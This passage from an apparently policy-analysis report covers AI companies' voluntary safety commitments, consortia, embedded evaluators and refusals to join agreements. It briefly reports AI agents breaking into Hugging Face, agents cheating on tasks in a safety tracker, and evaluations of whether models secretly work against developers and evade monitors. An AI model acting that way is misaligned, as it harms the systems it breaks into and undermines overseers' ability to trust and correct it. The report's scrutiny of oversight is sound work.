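| Gatekeepers | None with much power | The industry's insurer | Some large customers; federal grant rules planned but delayed | Cinemas that the studios owned |
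| Ability to detect cheating | Poor, because companies assessed themselves | Good, with long inspections every two years | Poor for outsiders | Very good, because films are public |
| Government backstop | Pollution laws, but none that enforced the codes | A regulator that can shut a plant | Mostly voluntary guidance | Fear of censorship, which weakened after 1952 |
| Result | No sign of faster cuts in pollution, possibly fewer accidents | All joined, and plants became more reliable | Most capacity joined, but others could decline to screen | Most outsiders complied until the 1950s |

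A large membership was not enough to make a scheme work. Responsible Care covered most of the chemical industry's output, but its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Members of the gene synthesis consortium hold a larger share of their market, but the consortium has little power over companies that have not joined.

The two schemes that controlled nearly every company had a gatekeeper that companies could not easily avoid. A nuclear utility without insurance, or a studio that could not show its film in good cinemas, would have faced a penalty far larger than the cost of complying, while a chemical company outside Responsible Care faced almost no penalty. In the worked example with six AI developers, a consortium likewise needed benefits and penalties worth more than 8 to bring in the last two.

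Someone must also be able to check whether a company complies, and failing an inspection must have consequences. INPO's inspectors could affect a utility's insurance premiums, its chief executive's reputation and, through the NRC, its permission to operate. The chemical industry's auditors had much less effect, at least on average. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study for the Criminology Research Council, similarly suggested that, under Responsible Care, most firms may ultimately comply voluntarily only if the code is forced on the few that take advantage of them.

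Government power helped even when officials seldom used it. The NRC could close a plant that INPO had failed to improve, and Hollywood became strict when it feared official censorship. In the chemical industry, the law also helped by making every large plant report its toxic emissions, which let neighbours and researchers compare members with non-members. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

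Whether outsiders can take members' customers also matters. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so they did not lose business to less careful utilities. DNA companies compete on price and speed, so the time a member spends checking orders gives its rivals an advantage.

These four cases were hand-picked and differ in too many ways to prove a general rule. Other industries might show a different pattern. Nuclear power had an insurer, a regulator, regular inspections and little competition, so nobody can be sure which of these was essential. The film case suggests that a gatekeeper can secure compliance without a regulator enforcing the rules directly, but only where cheating is easy to see.

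AI shares some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few frontier developers, and an accident at one can cause trouble for the rest. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the Federal Trade Commission investigated Anthropic as well. Embedded evaluators could serve as inspectors like INPO's, with long access to a company and enough knowledge to understand what they see.

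In other ways frontier AI is closer to gene synthesis. Developers compete fiercely, speed is valuable, and customers cannot see how carefully a company tested its model. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model, but no US agency can license AI developers and shut them down, as the NRC can with nuclear plants. Chipmakers and cloud companies might one day refuse to supply developers that do not follow an industry body's rules, as cinemas refused to show films without the Code's approval, though Meta's own data centres would protect it from much of that pressure.

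The nuclear insurer would be harder to copy. Even if Congress made frontier developers carry insurance, insurers would have to estimate the cost of accidents that have never happened, using inspections that are just beginning.

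## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary promises

AI companies have been making voluntary safety promises since 2023, which is long enough to see how well they keep them. This record matters to any developer thinking of joining a consortium because, in the worked example where non-members take business, one member that only pretended to follow the rule left the three honest members worse off than if they had never started.

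### The White House commitments of 2023

Eight more companies joined the original seven signatories in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on their eight commitments, which included testing models for dangers, sharing information and protecting model weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model).

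The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems. Two of them separately scored every company on every test, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, passing 25 of the 30 tests (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%, Nvidia 50% and Cohere 43%. Apple came last with 13%.

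Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its detailed results, where Palantir gets full marks instead of none. Averages were also low for rewarding outsiders who find flaws (34%) and for testing models (35%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test on sharing non-public information with the government. Labelling AI-made images and audio had the highest average, 92%, but companies that made no image or audio models passed automatically.

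These scores measure what companies disclose, and their conduct may be better or worse. A company that guarded its weights carefully would score zero if it published nothing about this for fear of helping thieves, while one that ignored its own excellent published security policy could get full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something that contradicted them. Meta, for example, passed the test on protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

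The low score for rewarding outsiders is harder to excuse, because a reward works only if outsiders know about it. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on this measure.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the rest, which seems encouraging for a consortium. Membership directly helped with only one of the 30 tests, on sharing information about risks, and that test is worth about 3 percentage points. The six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, so it is hard to tell whether the Forum improved their behaviour or attracted companies that were already more willing. The other early signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, but it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

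The wording of the commitments made them hard to enforce even in public debate. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. A company whose new model only matched its rivals' could have said the commitments did not apply. The September version changed the comparison to the company's own best model.

### The Seoul frameworks and their escape clauses

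The main promise at Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris the following February. By METR's count in March 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Several published in the last days before the summit. xAI had only a draft ready, promised a final version within three months and took about six.

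The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares nine large developers, found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework. Both had signed the commitments at Seoul, Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu, so they were about sixteen months late when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. Some of the index's reviewers nevertheless raised companies' grades slightly for signing such commitments.

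The signatories had promised not only to publish a framework but also not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below the limits they had set. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

- Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.
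- OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently.
- Google DeepMind effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated from its own.

The institute's reviewers found a different problem at xAI, whose framework sets risk limits but has no procedure linking them to release decisions. Few companies state their limits as numbers, so outsiders would struggle to tell when a company had crossed its limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

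A developer can honestly make a promise that depends on what its competitors do. In the worked example, a developer that followed the rule alone lost 8, and few boards would accept a comparable loss for long. Such a promise could work well inside a consortium, because each member's restraint would meet the others' condition. But it gives a reluctant rival a lot of power. If Anthropic will pause only when every company near the frontier does, one company that keeps going can release Anthropic from its promise, and then all the others that made similar promises.

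### How companies compare in 2026

The index also grades companies' safety practices more widely. Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk testing to protection for whistleblowers. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3, where 2.0 is a C. The December 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

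| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

Meta improved more than any other company while its chief executive was avoiding joint bodies, which somewhat supports his claim that a company can improve alone. Meta is still well behind the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing an even worse disaster.

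The index has some of the same weaknesses as the White House study. The institute relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies tell it, and admits that it may undervalue things like safety culture that are hard to document. The experts could also weight the indicators within each area as they liked.

A company could also reasonably object to the publisher. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator covers companies' attitudes to safety laws. Two others give credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. However, if the experts weighted the indicators within each area equally, these last two would make up only a thirtieth of the overall grade, too little to explain why Anthropic scored four times as high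 as xAI.

A bigger problem for anyone using the index now is that its evidence stops on 3 June, and OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in the following month. OpenAI shared the top grade for risk assessment with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the institute ranked it first in that area. The index did identify a relevant weakness, though. OpenAI told the institute that it had completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the break-in involved a model it had not released.

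### Whether supporters of a joint body have better-behaved models

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies planning a joint standards body, lead the index. How their models behave is a better test than the index. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

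| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company's opinion of joint bodies is a poor guide to how any one of its models will behave. The first three rows seem to show that companies in favour of joint standards build better-behaved models, but Google's two models are 54.8 percentage points apart, more than the 50.1 points between OpenAI's model and Grok 4.7. Musk, who runs Grok's developer, also supported Amodei's call for common standards in September.

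The gap between Google's models may exist because Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation and belongs to Google's cheaper, faster line. Google may have learned to prevent more cheating since building it, or may have spent less effort on a cheaper product. Either way, a consortium would need to test each model instead of trusting the company's name.

Tests can also miss cheating. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to check models' reasoning and actions. The institute treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may overlook some cases. Cheating in a test also does not show that a company has broken a promise, since none of these companies promised that its agents would never cheat.

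### Outside evaluators after the accord

The White House accord called for each of its six signatories to have an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had gone further on 12 September, more than two weeks earlier. Amodei promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since named evaluators. The other signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have until 31 December to hire an auditor. Google and Meta have some experience with outside evaluation, because METR has run pilot risk assessments with both.

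Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access to its systems as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined deletions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what was deleted. METR had published reviews of Anthropic's risk report by early November.

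Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three levels of access, and METR is at the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit, is at the lowest and needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. One Reuters source said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

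OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
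|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Covers one run, and less than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
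| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give the evaluators much less access than an employee has. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is one of the main jobs Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. Mother Jones objected that a company under independent investigation should not have the final say over much of what the investigators examine. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism.

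OpenAI responds that this is a first phase, and that evaluators can use some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data, depending on the task. Transluce and OpenAI also plan to do a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. Apollo's terms are already better than METR's were in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published about another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot ask for deletions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

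The companies' worries about secrecy have some basis, because evaluators may work for several rivals and have weaker security than the companies they inspect. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### Who pays the evaluators

Donations fund METR's work, although AI companies also give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide describes the deal's $1 billion as the amount each company expects to invest in AI safety over five years, whereas The American Conservative had reported it as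 Accenture's fee.

Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which it evaluates. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture is large enough that losing Anthropic would not ruin it, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. OpenAI faces a similar question about the independence of Goodfire, which it considered buying for over $5 billion, according to The Information.

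Donations avoid this conflict of interest but may not pay for enough evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), said evaluators needed "a viable business model". A consortium could help by collecting a fee from every member and assigning the evaluators itself, so that no developer chose or directly paid its own evaluator.

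### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which had examined the break-in at OpenAI's invitation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

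OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to keep a personnel matter private, and employees who break rules can still be right about safety.

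The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators and would announce details within weeks. In November it announced the details for four evaluators, including METR. But Balesni said evaluators were still negotiating in his last week at the company for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise.

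The dismissals could weaken the evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, and Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell Apollo as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules about what staff may share with evaluators.

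### Promises that outsiders could check

The record so far looks different for promises that outsiders could check and for those they could not.

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Yes | All sixteen companies did |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws (2023) | Yes | Eight of sixteen scored zero |
| Protect model weights (2023) | Barely, because the details are secret | Little disclosed, so mostly unknown |
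| Publish a safety framework (2024) | Yes | Ten of sixteen by March 2025, one of them only as a draft |
| Stop if risks pass a set limit (2024) | Only if the limit is measurable | Four leading companies weakened their pledges |
| Expand evaluators' access (September 2026) | Partly, through published terms | Anthropic close for METR; OpenAI well short of an employee's access |
| Hire an outside auditor (accord) | Yes | Two of six have named evaluators, with the deadline still to come |

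Companies appear to have kept the checkable promises more often, partly because nobody can properly count how often they kept the others. Wang and colleagues gave a company no credit when they found no public evidence, so a low security score may mean that the company broke its promise or only that it disclosed little. The checkable promises also tended to be easy to keep. Describing a new model's abilities helps to sell it, and a framework takes little work to write. Keeping the promise to stop could have made a company lose its lead, and several companies rewrote that promise.

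Checking seems to help even when it cannot force a company to act. Critics noticed xAI's missed deadline and the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's November terms because both companies had made definite commitments. The accord's next deadlines vary in how easy they will be to check. Anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor, but the companies have not said they will publish the internal standards due by 31 January. They have promised only to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to Reuters.

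Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part and which of those actions they would not have taken without the commitment. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

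## Which AI companies have refused to join, and what followed

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so nobody can expect such a report from them. Leading AI companies have stayed out of several other agreements too. Meta publicly declined one of them and gave its reasons. More often, a company's name is missing, and outsiders cannot tell whether it refused, was still deciding or was never invited.

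### Six agreements and their absentees

The Paris entry in the table uses the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office, as it appears in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

| Date | Agreement | Companies that joined | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and later Amazon and Meta | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers |
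| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen at first, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and more than a dozen smaller firms; xAI signed one chapter of three | Meta, which declined; the large Chinese developers |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders attended |
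| 9 November 2026 | Paris call for AI safety and security | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | No formal signatures; Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the launch | Reports of the launch do not mention Meta or xAI |

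Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all six. Google is missing only from the Paris call and Microsoft only from the accord, so neither seems to object to joint agreements in general. Meta has been more selective. It belongs to the Forum, signed at Seoul and helped to write the accord, but stayed out of the EU Code and the Paris call.

It is unclear why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. Jeff Bezos may not have been the right person to sign for Amazon, since he no longer runs it from day to day, but that does not explain why Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, did not sign. Hindustan Times also lists the head of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir among the guests who did not sign.

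Six weeks later Microsoft signed the Paris call, which is more demanding than the accord in some ways. Developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, and set up ways to shut the models off, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Signatories also agreed to put non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders will be able to compare companies, which the accord's confidential audits may never allow. However, BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

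Governments were also divided over the call. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Britain, Japan and the United States, represented by its treasury secretary, took part in the meeting but were not listed as signatories. The call remains open, so some of them may sign later.

A company can hardly refuse the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III launched them at Buckingham Palace after the companies helped draft them in confidential discussions. They include a rule that humans must still make any decision to kill or convict someone, and a call for international agreement on red lines such as AI that copies itself. They are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

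LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies agreed to the principles, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none has formally signed them and that they contain no reporting requirement. It would therefore be misleading to say that Meta refused the principles, or that a rival committed to them by attending a palace reception. The principles may matter more if governments build on them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

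### How the White House plan stalled

The opposition that seems to have mattered most came before there was an agreement to sign. In the summer of 2026 the White House was considering a body like FINRA that would review AI models before release. By late September the plan had stalled. Some of this account is public, but much of it comes from anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
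|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order that disclaims mandatory licensing | Published order |
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA | Published essay |
| Mid-August | Officials describe a similar plan to Trump, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic | Unnamed White House officials |
| Week of 17 August | Mark Zuckerberg tells Trump by phone that he opposes the plan | Unnamed senior White House official |
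| 21 August | David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues for voluntary ratings instead | Podcast |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms that it is working on standards with Google and Anthropic; Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown | Public statements |
| 24 September | The Information reports that the White House plan has stalled and that the three companies are planning a private body | Unnamed sources |
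| 29 September | Trump and six executives sign the accord | Published text |

The two sources on Trump's phone call to Zuckerberg emphasised different things. The White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the body. A second person, who had heard about the call, said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change course but wanted the body's appointees to share the president's preference for light regulation, Mint reported. Both accounts can be true, but the second makes it seem more likely that Zuckerberg expected the plan to go ahead than that he was trying to stop it.

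The call did not end the plan immediately, and officials were still discussing it on 4 September, according to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*. Their alternative was the scheme that Sacks favoured, a voluntary body modelled on the film industry's trade association. Sacks argued that the association had kept more intrusive government intervention away by promoting standards. He admires its film ratings, which replaced Hollywood's Production Code. He also said that Elon Musk supported the proposed body, but Musk did not respond when reporters asked.

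In May, Sacks had persuaded Trump in a single phone call to cancel the signing of an earlier AI order on the day of the ceremony, according to Politico's reporting as cited by 张. Other critics of the plan feared that voluntary tests before release would become customary and then compulsory. Trump had already ruled out mandatory licensing.

The Information's sources said that the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The timing and the two men's public statements fit that account. In September, for example, Huang said that each company was responsible for deploying its technology safely and argued against a coordinated pause, though he told an interviewer days later that if laboratories could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". The two men probably contributed to the plan's failure. But without the draft order or a named official's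 account, nobody outside the White House can say how much their opposition mattered compared with that of Sacks, or with Trump's own dislike of regulation.

The companies most likely to support the plan were also quiet. 张 found that in early September none of the main AI companies had publicly backed or opposed it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had welcomed the general idea in July, but the company declined to take an official position, and OpenAI and Google did not respond. So Trump heard a clear objection from the head of one large company while its rivals said little in public, which was unlikely to help them get a supervised body if they wanted one.

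Officials then left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, and the three turned to the Standards Authority. It will probably not cover Meta or most open-weight developers at first. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that such a body could become a barrier to open-weight developers, who would have little say in its rules. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the Authority would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution.

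Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, pointed out that industry would have run the body under both options, so even the lost plan would not have created a conventional regulator. Constantin also described a pattern in which binding reviews of AI came back as voluntary ones after companies had contacted the White House. The plan's loss in September mainly removed government supervision, along with the possibility of compulsory membership. Government supervision and compulsory membership let FINRA deal with brokers who would rather not join.

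Zuckerberg's part in the accord that followed is better established than his part in the plan's failure. Gold relied on one source for the first report, and two others confirmed it. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico then found five people familiar with the meeting who supported the account. Meta declined to comment.

### How a refusal weakens a rule

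When a developer stays out, a rule covers less of the market. Nobody can hold Google to the Paris call, for example, while it has not signed. It is much harder to estimate how much of the danger lies outside an agreement, because one reckless developer with few customers could pose more danger than a careful one with a billion.

Members may also fear losing business to the company that stayed out, though the evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten safety promises to depend partly on what their competitors do, which suggests that they worry about rivals in general. But there is no clear case of a company leaving an agreement because a particular rival refused to join. When Meta declined to sign the EU Code in July 2025, Anthropic and Google both announced within two weeks that they would. They may have felt safe doing so because Meta would face the same law.

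A refusal can also persuade a government that the industry has not agreed on anything. The best example is the stalled White House plan, because officials reportedly told the three companies to agree on a position first. If that is right, opponents can block a supervised body by making the lack of agreement obvious, without winning the argument against it. But the example relies on anonymous sources, and a government that wanted to regulate would not have needed consensus, since California passed SB 53 without it.

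The accord is the strongest evidence that a common standard can fall to the level the most reluctant firm will accept. It opens with Zuckerberg's position and sets no limit on the pace of development, yet Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it 17 days after asking for a coordinated slowdown. Every company in the table that took a public side in September's argument, from Anthropic to Meta, could sign the accord because it left almost all of their disagreements unresolved.

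Still, Trump might have wanted a mild agreement even if Meta had asked for a strict one. When asked why the rules were not tougher, he replied that the AI chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The accord also did not stop its signatories from doing more, and Anthropic later gave METR far greater access than the text requires. A weak common standard is most harmful when governments or customers assume it is sufficient.

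### Declining a code that has a law behind it

Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice had much less effect on the rules themselves. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers of general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most powerful models. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright chapter an overreach.

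The Code describes one way to comply with the AI Act, so a company that declines it must find another. Meta must still meet all the act's duties, including having a policy for respecting copyright, and xAI must meet the transparency and copyright duties in its own way.

Signing has some advantages. The European Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that it could take their commitments into account when setting a fine. In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects other developers to show that their own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. If the Code called for a certain kind of outside evaluation and Meta preferred an internal one, Meta could use its own method but would have to persuade the Commission that it works, while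 a signatory that followed the Code would have much less to explain.

Enforcement seems to have had little effect on Meta so far. The Commission does not appear to have announced a case against Meta under these duties in the four months since it gained the power to fine developers, and Meta has until August 2027 to bring its older Llama models into compliance. The Commission may have used its power to request documents from Meta privately, but outsiders would not necessarily know.

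Meta has reason to take the threat seriously, however. In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, another law that applies to Meta without its consent, over the choice it gave Facebook and Instagram users about personalised advertising. Microsoft, by contrast, can ignore the White House accord without being asked how else it meets the accord's aims.

A company can escape its duties under European law only by keeping a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld new Llama models that could handle images, citing unpredictable regulation. Meta avoided the rules but gave up European users for those models, which matters to a company that wants its models used everywhere. The models were still on sale or free to download in the rest of the world, where European law protected nobody.

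### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Chinese developers are missing from nearly every list in the table. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed at Seoul, but no Chinese company signed the accord or the Paris call. In December 2024, however, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance had written. Those commitments resemble the Western ones in several respects. But neither group can inspect the other's members, so DeepSeek's signature gives an American developer no more reason to slow down.

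The absence of Chinese developers matters more because many of them publish open-weight models, which companies in other countries can run without the developers' help. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

Companies that publish their models' weights can still join an agreement. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both publish the weights of some models, signed the Paris call, as did Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of such models. But they cannot keep every promise the way a company with private weights can. Mistral can shut off a model on its own servers, as the call requires, while copies continue to run on other people's servers. Useful promises from these developers therefore have to cover what they do before they publish.

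The gap between open-weight and private models affects how long the members of a consortium could slow down without losing their lead. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best private models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Amazon's absence from both the accord and the Paris call is therefore important.

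If the members of a consortium have a lead of L months and slow to a fraction s of their earlier speed, an outsider that continues at full speed catches up after

L / (1 − s) months

With a lead of three months, this gives the following results.

| Members' speed | Months until the outsider is level | Months' worth of progress members make | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Half | 6 | 3 | 3 |
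| Three-quarters | 12 | 9 | 3 |

By the time the outsider draws level, members in every row have gained only three months compared with working at full speed, whether they use up their lead quickly or slowly. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, four to eight times as much. On these figures, a group of Western companies could not gain that much time on its own without falling behind, even if Meta joined.

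Three months could still be useful. Suppose a member discovers that its new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. If the member holds the model back and warns the software's makers, they would have about three months to fix the flaws before anyone could download a model with the same ability. A consortium could plan for short delays like this more easily than for a long slowdown.

Raschka's estimate is limited because it relies on benchmark scores, and a model can do well on those without matching its rivals at dangerous tasks. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, about twice Raschka's figure. His estimate also compares only models that the public can use, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Chinese developers may all have much stronger models in private. A new release on either side could also change the figure by months.

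The calculation also assumes that the outsider's speed does not depend on the members'. But developers that are behind can copy published methods or train their models on the leaders' answers. If the leaders slowed down, their followers would have less to copy and might slow down too, which would give the members more time than the table suggests. However, a developer that had caught up on its own would lose nothing, and a slowdown might even attract investors to it. The three-month figure is useful as evidence that a lead can be short, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many weeks to wait.

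### Careful outsiders and growing agreements

A company that does not sign is not necessarily more dangerous than one that does. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code and Meta did not, yet Meta scored about twice as high as xAI in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index. Signing is only a promise, so someone still has to inspect a company to find out how it behaves.

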